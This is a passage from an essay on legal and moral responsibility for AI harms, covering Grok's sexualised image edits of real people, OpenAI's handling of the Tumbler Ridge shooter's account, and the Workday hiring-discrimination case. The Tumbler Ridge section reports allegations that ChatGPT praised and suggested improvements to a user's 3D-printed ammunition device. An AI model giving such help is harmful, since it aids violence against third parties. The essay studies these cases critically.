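On Grisez's reading, we can ask whether xAI would have lost anything it wanted if all these users had edited pictures of landscapes instead. If it only wanted people to use its image tool, it would have lost nothing, and its help was material. But if it wanted the attention that these pictures attracted, they were a means to its end. Its help was then formal, even if the managers disliked the pictures, just as Christine disliked the escort service.

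French prosecutors suspect something like this. *Le Monde* reported in March, in an article to which Vergnolle links, that they think Musk may have encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. No court has tested the suspicion. Musk did repost pictures of himself, Bill Gates and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. This resembles the friend who praised the master's daring, since it showed users that X's owner found such pictures funny. It is weak evidence that he wanted strangers undressed, and even weaker evidence that he wanted this done to children. He said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors.

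The subscription rule of 9 January is ambiguous evidence of the company's intention. It could have reduced the number of pictures and made users easier to trace, but it also meant that people who wanted such pictures from the public account had to pay for access. Subscribers owe the fee whether or not they make any such picture, whereas a share of a thief's proceeds depends on the theft, so the rule alone does not prove a bad intention. An internal message recommending that the company keep the feature open because it was selling subscriptions would come close to proving one.

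Flannery would ask whether the company's act makes sense apart from the users' wrong. Offering an image editor plainly does. A decision to let it keep undressing people after the user has said that the people pictured did not consent makes sense only as a service to the wrong, like handing a surgeon the instruments for an abortion. But Reuters' tests do not show that anyone made such a decision. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three members for most of 2025, which suggests neglect. She concludes that the safeguards "were removed, or never built", in the name of speed, edginess and market value. The difference matters because someone who removes a safeguard must have a purpose in doing so, while a safeguard can be missing because nobody cared enough to build it.

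So the warnings did not by themselves turn material cooperation into formal cooperation on either reading. But once warned, xAI could no longer plead ignorance and needed a serious reason to carry on. Musk responded to the British government's threats by saying it wanted an excuse for censorship. Freedom of expression is a serious reason for some of what Grok made, such as a mocking picture of a politician. It does not justify undressing private women, let alone children, and xAI could have refused those requests while keeping the rest of the tool. The January restrictions show that the company could act within days once it chose to. They did not stop every such image, which shows that complete prevention is hard. That difficulty would be a fair defence where users went to great lengths to get round a filter, but not where Grok granted plain requests.

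### X, the app stores and the chipmakers

X published the pictures. For many of the women, this was probably a worse injury than the making of them, because a picture that stays on one man's computer does not reach their employers or children. X was also the company that could delete the pictures. Its help in spreading them was immediate cooperation for the same reasons as xAI's help in making them, and since one owner controlled both companies, X can hardly claim that it knew less.

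Apple and Google supplied the X and Grok apps through their stores. In January campaigners and three US senators asked them to stop, saying that the apps broke the stores' own rules. The stores' help is mediate, and it is material on both readings because people use the apps for many other things. After the letters, however, the stores knew that people were using the apps to do harm. One reason to keep X is that many innocent people rely on it for news and conversation. Removing the Grok app would have affected the public less, but it would also have prevented less harm, since anyone can open Grok in a browser. The strongest argument for removal is that the threat of it might have made xAI act sooner.

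An app that only undresses people in images is different, because distributing it has no purpose apart from the wrong. On Flannery's reading, a store that knowingly offers one cooperates formally. Much of this trade happens outside the large platforms. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight of the women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For others, the search found pages that advertised an undressing tool beside their biography, or records of material that had since disappeared. Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. They therefore want legal duties for the businesses these sites depend on, including app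 stores, payment firms and hosts.

The firms that made xAI's chips are like the woodcutter. They knew their customer ran a chatbot, but the same chips serve every other use of the model, and a chipmaker cannot see or refuse individual requests. An ordinary commercial reason is enough to justify such remote help, but it does not excuse a hosting company that knowingly rents servers to an undressing site.

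### The user's offence, the platform's duties and the developer's product

In Britain, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, including one made with AI, was already a crime. On 6 February, as the inquiries were starting, it also became unlawful to create such an image or request its creation (Ofcom, 2026). The ban on requests suits AI tools, since a user might otherwise argue that the tool created the image.

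Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties on X whether or not it wanted the pictures. X must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once it knows about it. Ofcom can fine a company that fails in these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the EU, X must identify and reduce the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

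The British Act was poorly suited to regulating the developer. It mainly covers services through which users encounter one another's content, so Ofcom could investigate the pictures posted on X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, though it could still ask whether that service kept children away from pornography. On the portrait-studio argument, making the picture is at least as central to the wrong as displaying it, yet Ofcom could investigate only the publisher over the illegal images. The data-protection authority opened an inquiry into both companies.

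EU law now regulates the developer's product directly. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not address sexualised images of real people, but the Council and Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids providers to market a system if making such images is its intended purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) sets out.

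This is close to the scholastic distinction. A provider in the first situation intends the wrong, while a provider in the second merely contributes to it without taking the care that might have excused the contribution. The law punishes both, and in the second situation it does so without proof of what the provider wanted. That makes a case against a company like xAI much easier to prove than it would be under a test of intention, or under the actual-knowledge requirement of an American aiding-and-abetting claim.

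The ban covers use of a system only by a deployer who means to make the forbidden material, so it seems to leave out the private individuals who typed most of the requests. For pictures of adults, it covers only realistic images of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) exclude partly nude pictures that show neither, so many of January's bikini pictures would have fallen outside the ban.

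### A model that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model and run it. xAI has done this with two older versions of Grok. A developer that does this cannot read or refuse users' requests, close their accounts or recall the copies. People can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

By the usual measure, such a developer is much further removed from an abusive picture than xAI was, because other people's free decisions come in between. Somebody has to install the model, perhaps retrain it and open a website, and then a user has to choose a victim. The developer knows that some people will do this, but not who or when. Its cooperation is mediate and remote, and it is material unless the developer released the model to enable such uses.

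Liguori's formula, however, leaves out whether the helper can stop. A shopkeeper who hears about a burglary can refuse to sell the next ladder, and xAI could change its service on any day. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes one decision that covers everything people will do with the model for years. Nobody can later accuse the developer of carrying on after a warning, because it has nothing left to stop. The warnings it can foresee therefore have to count when it decides to publish. Grisez's wider list of effects can include this, so the developer needs a weightier reason than remoteness alone would suggest, especially where the foreseeable harm includes abuse images of children.

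The reasons for release can also be weighty. Outside researchers can examine the model, a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company, and a few large firms do not get to decide what everyone else may build. These benefits last as long as the harm does. Developers may add that similar models are already available, so holding back one more would prevent little, which on Grisez's account weakens the case for refusing. But every developer can make this argument, and it fails for a model that is much better at making realistic pictures of people than those already available.

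On balance, publishing a general image model seems justifiable if the developer first takes the precautions it cannot take afterwards, such as removing abusive and sexual images from the training data and testing what the model will produce. These precautions also hinder artists and doctors, who have good uses for pictures of naked bodies. Without them, the developer's distance from the harm is a poor excuse, because little is left for anyone else to decide if the model makes the forbidden pictures as soon as someone installs it.

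The EU ban is similarly limited. It applies to a provider whose system can produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification", so it should not cover a developer whose model others must first substantially rebuild. Providers must also correct misuse that comes to light, but only through measures that are reasonable given how they released the system. The recitals specifically mention open-source releases. A developer could publish a safer version of such a model, but the old copies would remain in use.

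Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model for others takes over the position that xAI had. Someone who uses a downloaded model to run a website for undressing people in images decides which requests to refuse and delivers each finished picture. Unlike xAI, this person has no general image service to cite in their defence. The site exists only because customers want these pictures, and its income depends on supplying them, so the operator's help is formal cooperation on both readings.

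## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: what a company owes when it suspects a user

xAI learned from journalists and governments what people were doing with Grok. OpenAI's warning came from its own software and staff. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). More than seven months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account because of what she wrote there, and had not told the police.

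### The decision in June 2025

Over several days that June, she described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Would open communication from Open AI have helped prevent this tragedy?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that some employees saw these as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). About a dozen people joined the discussion, according to Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

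O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They closed the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

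The letter also announces looser criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral, and under the new rules the company would report the June account. O'Leary writes that work on the criteria began "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed. Solomon later said that OpenAI would recheck its old cases, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

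In the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. By then the lawsuits had begun. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims. The province sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

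The apology and the new criteria are weaker evidence than they seem. American courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as evidence of earlier negligence, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. The conversations will be better evidence. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives.

### Answering and keeping silent

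Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made a different accusation against OpenAI, that ChatGPT advised the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The gunman killed two people and wounded six, and Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 (Schneider (2026), *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). He says the accused man asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would meet more people on campus (Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026)). If ChatGPT were a person, he said, it would face murder charges. In a civil suit over the same shooting, OpenAI replies that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

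The Florida accusation concerns the answers the service gave. Aquinas lists "counsel", or advice, among the ways to share in an injustice, and an adviser can be responsible without holding any office. But a human adviser hears the questions, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have heard the ones asked in Florida. Those questions are alarming only in combination, since a hunter might ask which ammunition fits a gun and a new student might ask when the campus is busy. OpenAI's responsibility would therefore depend, as xAI's did, on what its staff had designed the service to detect and refuse.

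In British Columbia the main accusation is that people at the company did read the conversations and kept quiet. The two cases may turn out to be more alike than this suggests. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor "a central issue". *Mother Jones*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device the user had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will have to answer for helping the user as well as for keeping quiet, and such help would be wrong even if the company had no special duty.

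### Three ways of doing nothing

The last three of Aquinas's nine ways are silence, not preventing and not denouncing. He explains them as withholding the command or advice that would have stopped a thief, withholding help that would have stopped him, and concealing him afterwards. By these definitions, calling the police in June 2025 would have been a way of preventing the crime, although "denouncing" sounds like the better word. OpenAI can hardly be guilty of not denouncing, since it contacted the RCMP after the shootings. British Columbia's attorney general complained that it refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), but by then nobody was hiding the culprit.

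The remaining accusation is failure to prevent, which Aquinas limits to people who can and should prevent the wrong. Whether OpenAI could have prevented the shooting is uncertain. If it had reported the user, officers might have visited the house and found reason to remove any guns, or they might have spoken to a quiet teenager and left. The families will have to persuade a court that a report would probably have changed what happened more than seven months later.

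Whether OpenAI should have acted depends on what would have given it a duty to act. In Aquinas's scheme, knowledge alone does not create a duty, so the neighbour who saw the ladder owed no restitution. OpenAI's reviewers knew less than she did. They had read violent scenarios, which novelists and angry teenagers also write, and they disagreed about what the scenarios meant.

The reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent, given how long the user waited. In that case the mistake, if there was one, was in the test, which excluded a dangerous person who was not about to act. Whoever set the policy made that decision, more than the people who applied it that week.

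Another possible source of the duty is control. OpenAI decides who may use ChatGPT and what it will answer, so it has good reason to refuse help with weapons, close dangerous accounts and stop the same people from coming back. But closing an account doesn't let it control what happens in a house in British Columbia. A barman who throws out a man for shouting that he will shoot his wife has used all the control he has, but most people would still expect him to call somebody because of what he heard.

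A duty based on a promise comes closest to Aquinas's reasoning about rulers, who were paid to keep justice. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes software that scans conversations and trained staff who review what it flags. The company says "we notify law enforcement" when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. Making this commitment resembles taking a job as a watchman. People harmed after April could appeal to it, but it came too late for Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had only an internal threshold that nobody in the town had relied on.

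If the duty is based on watching, a company that never looked at its users' conversations would owe nothing, which is awkward. One answer is that not looking can be careless under the rule on foreseeable risks from Garcia's case, because a company can foresee that some of its chatbot's users will want help with violence. But this answer pushes every company towards reading more of what its users write.

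### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Common-law courts start from a similar position. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown normally owes no damages, and nobody has a general duty to control another adult or warn people about him. The exceptions cover people who created the danger, took on the task of protecting someone, or had a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person.

The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, thought him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed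 her.

The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or should conclude by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court found that the campus police had no such duty because they had no special relationship with Tarasoff or the student. The case is therefore an odd model for a duty to inform the police, since the psychologist had already informed them.

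California soon limited the rule. In 1980 the same court refused to apply it to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, because he had not identified a particular child. A 1985 statute protects therapists from such suits unless the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's letter seems to imply the June conversations included no clear target, so even a therapist who had heard them might have owed nothing under Californian law.

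If the cases move to Canada, the nearest precedent may be *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose information protected by lawyer-client privilege because an identifiable group faced a clear, serious and imminent danger. A school might be such a group. But the ruling permits disclosure without making anyone liable for keeping silent.

No court appears to have extended *Tarasoff* to an AI company. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, leaves open whether chatbot companies have a duty to identify likely misuse and dangerous users. The families can argue that people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, and that OpenAI, unlike Twitter in *Taamneh*, had concerns about a particular account. OpenAI can answer that a therapist examines a patient in person and has professional standards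 for judging danger, while its reviewers read fragments written by strangers.

### Fourteen harmless people for every real threat

The main argument against a broad duty is that real attackers are extremely rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users in a year and that 100 of them are planning a serious attack. The company's software flags 90 of these and wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand. Human reviewers then pass on eight in ten of the real cases they see and one in a hundred of the harmless users they see.

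| | Planning an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Reported to the police after review | 72 | about 1,000 |

If the company had to report everyone the software flagged, the police would hear about some 1,100 harmless people for each real threat, even though the software correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users. Human review before reporting would reduce this to about 14, but reviewers would miss 18 of the 90 attackers the software detected, and they would read the conversations of 100,000 people who have done nothing wrong. If only ten users were planning attacks, the police would hear about roughly 140 harmless people for each real threat, even after review.

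Whether 14 is too many depends on what the police do. Most people would probably accept 14 tactful visits to stop one massacre, but 14 armed searches of teenagers' bedrooms are much harder to accept, and one of them might end in a death. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI was cautious for a similar reason, because it feared how police arriving unannounced would affect young people.

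Law professor Michael Geist opposes a reporting duty partly for reasons of privacy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and would be hard to limit to chatbots, because emails, text messages and stored documents also pass through technology companies. If the standard for reporting were too low, the police would in effect be reading private writing without a judge first deciding whether there was reason to look.

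People might also stop confiding in chatbots. William Clark, a dissenting judge in *Tarasoff*, warned that if therapists had to report dangerous patients, those patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and violence might increase. The economist Griffin Edwards later compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. The estimate could reflect other differences between the states, and talking to a chatbot is not treatment. Still, somebody with violent thoughts and no plan may be safer talking to a chatbot that urges them to seek help than talking to nobody.

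These objections are strong against a duty to report everything suspicious, which the law professor Emily Laidlaw calls "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). They are weaker against reporting the June account, because software had already flagged its conversations to employees, some of whom wanted to call the police. But it would help to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming that summer and belonged to harmless people. Geist's alternative to a reporting duty would partly answer this, because he wants companies to publish their referral standards and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police.

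Canada's government has moved in that direction. It asked an expert panel whether reporting imminent threats should be compulsory, according to The Logic, and then introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", to have crisis protocols for violence and self-harm (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026), and to be open about their thresholds for reporting (Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*).

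A narrower duty than the one Geist fears would avoid most of his objections. A company that already reviews conversations would have to do so competently, keep out the people it bans, and tell the police when its own reviewers conclude that someone is seriously dangerous. Under such a rule, the dispute over June 2025 would depend largely on what happened inside OpenAI. If the province is right that leaders overruled a recommendation from staff, they would need a better reason than the wish to avoid trouble. If the reviewers honestly disagreed and the company followed those who were more cautious about telling the police, the decision would be much harder to call a breach, however badly it turned out.

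## Workday's hiring software: harm without anyone who intends it

Many of Grok's users wanted to humiliate someone. In the best-known American lawsuit over AI in hiring, by contrast, the judge has rejected the claim that Workday, the software's maker, intended to discriminate. The case continues without that claim.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has a disability. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, which sells software for managing staff, and he says all of them turned him down. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

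The plaintiffs say that Workday's system received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had an independent one-in-13 chance of an offer, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be about one in 2,700. So his applications probably had something in common that counted against them, which may have been the software, his résumé or his choice of jobs. But some of Workday's millions of applicants will have such a run through bad luck alone.

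### What the software does

The main tool in the case, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley also alleges that a tool called the Assessment Connector can learn which groups an employer has disfavoured and recommend them less often. Workday replies that this tool only connects employers to other firms' products. Both accounts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

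Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions, and that nobody trained them to use or identify race, age or disability. This is a good answer to a charge of deliberate discrimination, but software can disadvantage older people without receiving a birth date, for example by favouring recent graduates. Another plaintiff, a cancer survivor, alleges that the tools use gaps in employment and medical leave as signs of illness, according to HR Dive (2026).

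### Unequal results without proof of intent

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination at work, as the law firm Ogletree explains. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of their race, sex or age. Disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others, and it can be unlawful even if nobody intended it.

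The Supreme Court accepted the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones and had little to do with the jobs. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful despite the lack of intent.

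In an invented example, an employer uses screening software to choose whom to interview:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Interviewed | 300 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |

The older group's rate is 60% of the younger group's (18 ÷ 30). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but the same calculation can be applied to age. The employer would have had to interview 120 older applicants to reach 80%, and 150 to match the younger group's rate.

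Sample size also matters. With these numbers, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. If the employer had interviewed three of ten younger applicants and one of five older ones, the ratio would also be below 80%, but interviewing one more of the older applicants would reverse the result.

Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, plaintiffs who show an unequal rate must also show that a particular practice caused it. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Suppose the software rewards recent training certificates. The employer might prove that the job needs up-to-date skills, and the plaintiffs might answer that a short practical test would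 identify those skills and let more older people through. Employers can defend age cases more easily, because they need only show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

The US government now opposes much of this. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that unequal results should lead to liability only if they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It argues that employers will otherwise adjust their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the white candidates had done better. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, replied that the opinion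 relies heavily on a concurrence no other justice joined.

The constitutional worry is reasonable when an employer changes results to produce a racial balance, but weaker when it drops a criterion that never helped to identify good workers. The EEOC nevertheless plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, and its agenda gives January 2027 as the effective date, according to Ogletree. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability will outlast them, since Congress put it into the statute in 1991. The government's opinion does not bind judges, and it concerns Title VII, while the age claim rests on another law. If courts adopted its reasoning for all such claims, a software company that did not intend to discriminate would have little to fear from applicants like Mobley.

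### Whether the vendor can be the employer's agent

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. Uber, for example, would probably have had to pay for its safety driver's negligence. Another relationship that creates this liability is agency, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The principal answers for what the agent does within the authority the principal has given. A company whose sales agent lies to a customer usually cannot escape liability by blaming the agent.

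Mobley used agency law in the other direction, to sue the agent. Federal discrimination laws mainly regulate employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs he wanted. After the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, he added the argument that Workday was the employers' agent. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that argument to proceed. She rejected the alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. But she thought it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring function of rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview. She relied on a 1984 appeals decision that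 an agent can be independently liable when an employer delegates such functions, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes.

In Lin's example, an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview anyone above a limit, and the spreadsheet's maker is not liable. On Mobley's account, Workday differs because its software takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants over others. Much of the case depends on this distinction, which is a matter of degree. An employer chooses the skills in its advertisement, but Workday's software determines what counts as evidence of them and how well an applicant matches.

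In June 2026 Lin applied a similar principle to the claims under California law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday is directly liable under that law for its own part in regulated activities, whether or not its customers are liable. Suing the vendor does not release the employers that use such tools, and Employment Law Worldview reports that other applicants have sued them.

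### Fifteen thousand applicants and a missing column

On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group for the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. They qualify only if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. People have to join individually, and more than 15,000 have done so.

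Workday objected that applicants differ in their qualifications and that employers use the features differently. Lin answered that all members shared one question, whether the recommendation system put older people at a disadvantage. Even an unqualified applicant can ask the court to stop a practice that makes people compete on unequal terms, though that applicant might not be entitled to damages. Workday also warned that the group could run to hundreds of millions, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed.

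Workday has lost most of the later arguments about whether the law applies. In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held the opposite. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal of that ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn their race, sex, age and disability claims into class actions. In its reply of 10 November, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company also wants to break up the age group. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the group's 15,000 members, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data contain no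 ages.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This helps explain why a long run of rejections does not by itself show that the software is at fault. But it shows little about whether the tools are fair, because most applications fail everywhere, and what matters is how much more often they fail for older people. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because without them or a good substitute, nobody can fill in a table like the invented one. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

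### An airline that disowned its chatbot

Workday argues that responsibility lies with the companies that use its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a company tried to pass responsibility on to the software it used. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, explained on another page of the website, did not allow claims after travel.

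Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the airline seemed to be treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, meaning carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it.

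The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the answer, because companies are usually responsible for what their authorised representatives tell customers. A chatbot is not a legal person, so the tribunal treated its false statement as Air Canada's own. It did not need to know who had supplied the chatbot or how it worked.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning would also apply to employers. An employer that rejects someone because of a low score has itself rejected that person. If employers could blame the software and the vendor could blame the employers, an applicant would have nobody to sue.

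### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act is meant to divide responsibility in advance. It classes hiring software as high-risk, so a company like Workday would have the duties of a provider, and each employer that used its software would have those of a deployer. Before selling the system, the provider must check the system's data for possible biases, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

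Under Article 26, an employer that deploys the system must, besides overseeing and monitoring it, follow the provider's instructions and make sure that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative. It must stop using the system if it finds a serious risk, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. These duties match what each side can do, since an employer cannot inspect the training data and the provider cannot see whether a recruiter ever disagrees with a score.

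Under Article 25, an employer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then normally give the employer the information and technical access it needs.

None of the hiring duties applies yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act itself will give a rejected applicant no compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity, so an applicant would have to rely on discrimination law. In the EU, that law also prohibits indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact.

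### Models without a fixed purpose

Duties are harder to divide when the tool is a general-purpose model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute the difference to how developers build task-specific and general-purpose systems. Developers train a task-specific system, such as one that scores applications, on examples with known outcomes and test it on held-back examples. The testers know the inputs and the expected outputs, so they can compare selection rates for different groups.

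A general-purpose language model instead learns by predicting missing words in vast amounts of text. Another company can later adapt it without knowing how the developer built it, for a task the developer may not know about. One model may write children's stories, draft contracts and rank job applicants, and each use carries different risks. Regulators who write rules for the model itself must therefore rely on technical features such as its size or the computing power used in training, which are poor guides to whether it treats applicants fairly. Wang and colleagues recommend that rules focus on particular uses and their effects.

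Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 résumés into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. Under Article 25, the employer has probably changed the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, which would require it to examine data it has never seen. The chatbot's developer need not give the employer the information and access that Article 25 otherwise requires if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The employer would then have the most to prove, even though the developer knows the model better.

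A developer cannot list every later use of its model, but this excuses it only for uses that are hard to foresee. Hiring is an obvious one, and Wang and colleagues use it as an example. The developer could give the model the same résumé with different names or graduation years and see whether its ranking changes. The results would depend partly on how a recruiter phrased the request, so this test could not replace the employer's own.

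### Unjust results and unjust people

Liguori's test applies only where there is a principal wrongdoer. If Workday's engineers wanted accurate matches and the employers wanted good staff, there was no bad will for anyone to share or contribute to. By this test alone, a moralist would find no cooperation in wrongdoing, even if the software had halved every older applicant's chances.

Aquinas allows for injustice without an unjust intention. In the *Summa theologiae*, he writes that someone who does an unjust thing without knowing that it is unjust does injustice only "materially", and does not become an unjust person. He also writes that it is right to make a man a teacher because he has enough knowledge, but unjust to do so because he is rich or a relative. By that standard, software that marks people down for something irrelevant to the job distributes interviews unjustly, whatever its makers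 intended. The test in *Griggs* is similar, and neither test condemns an unequal result in itself. If fewer older applicants had a licence that the job required, the difference in selection rates could be fair.

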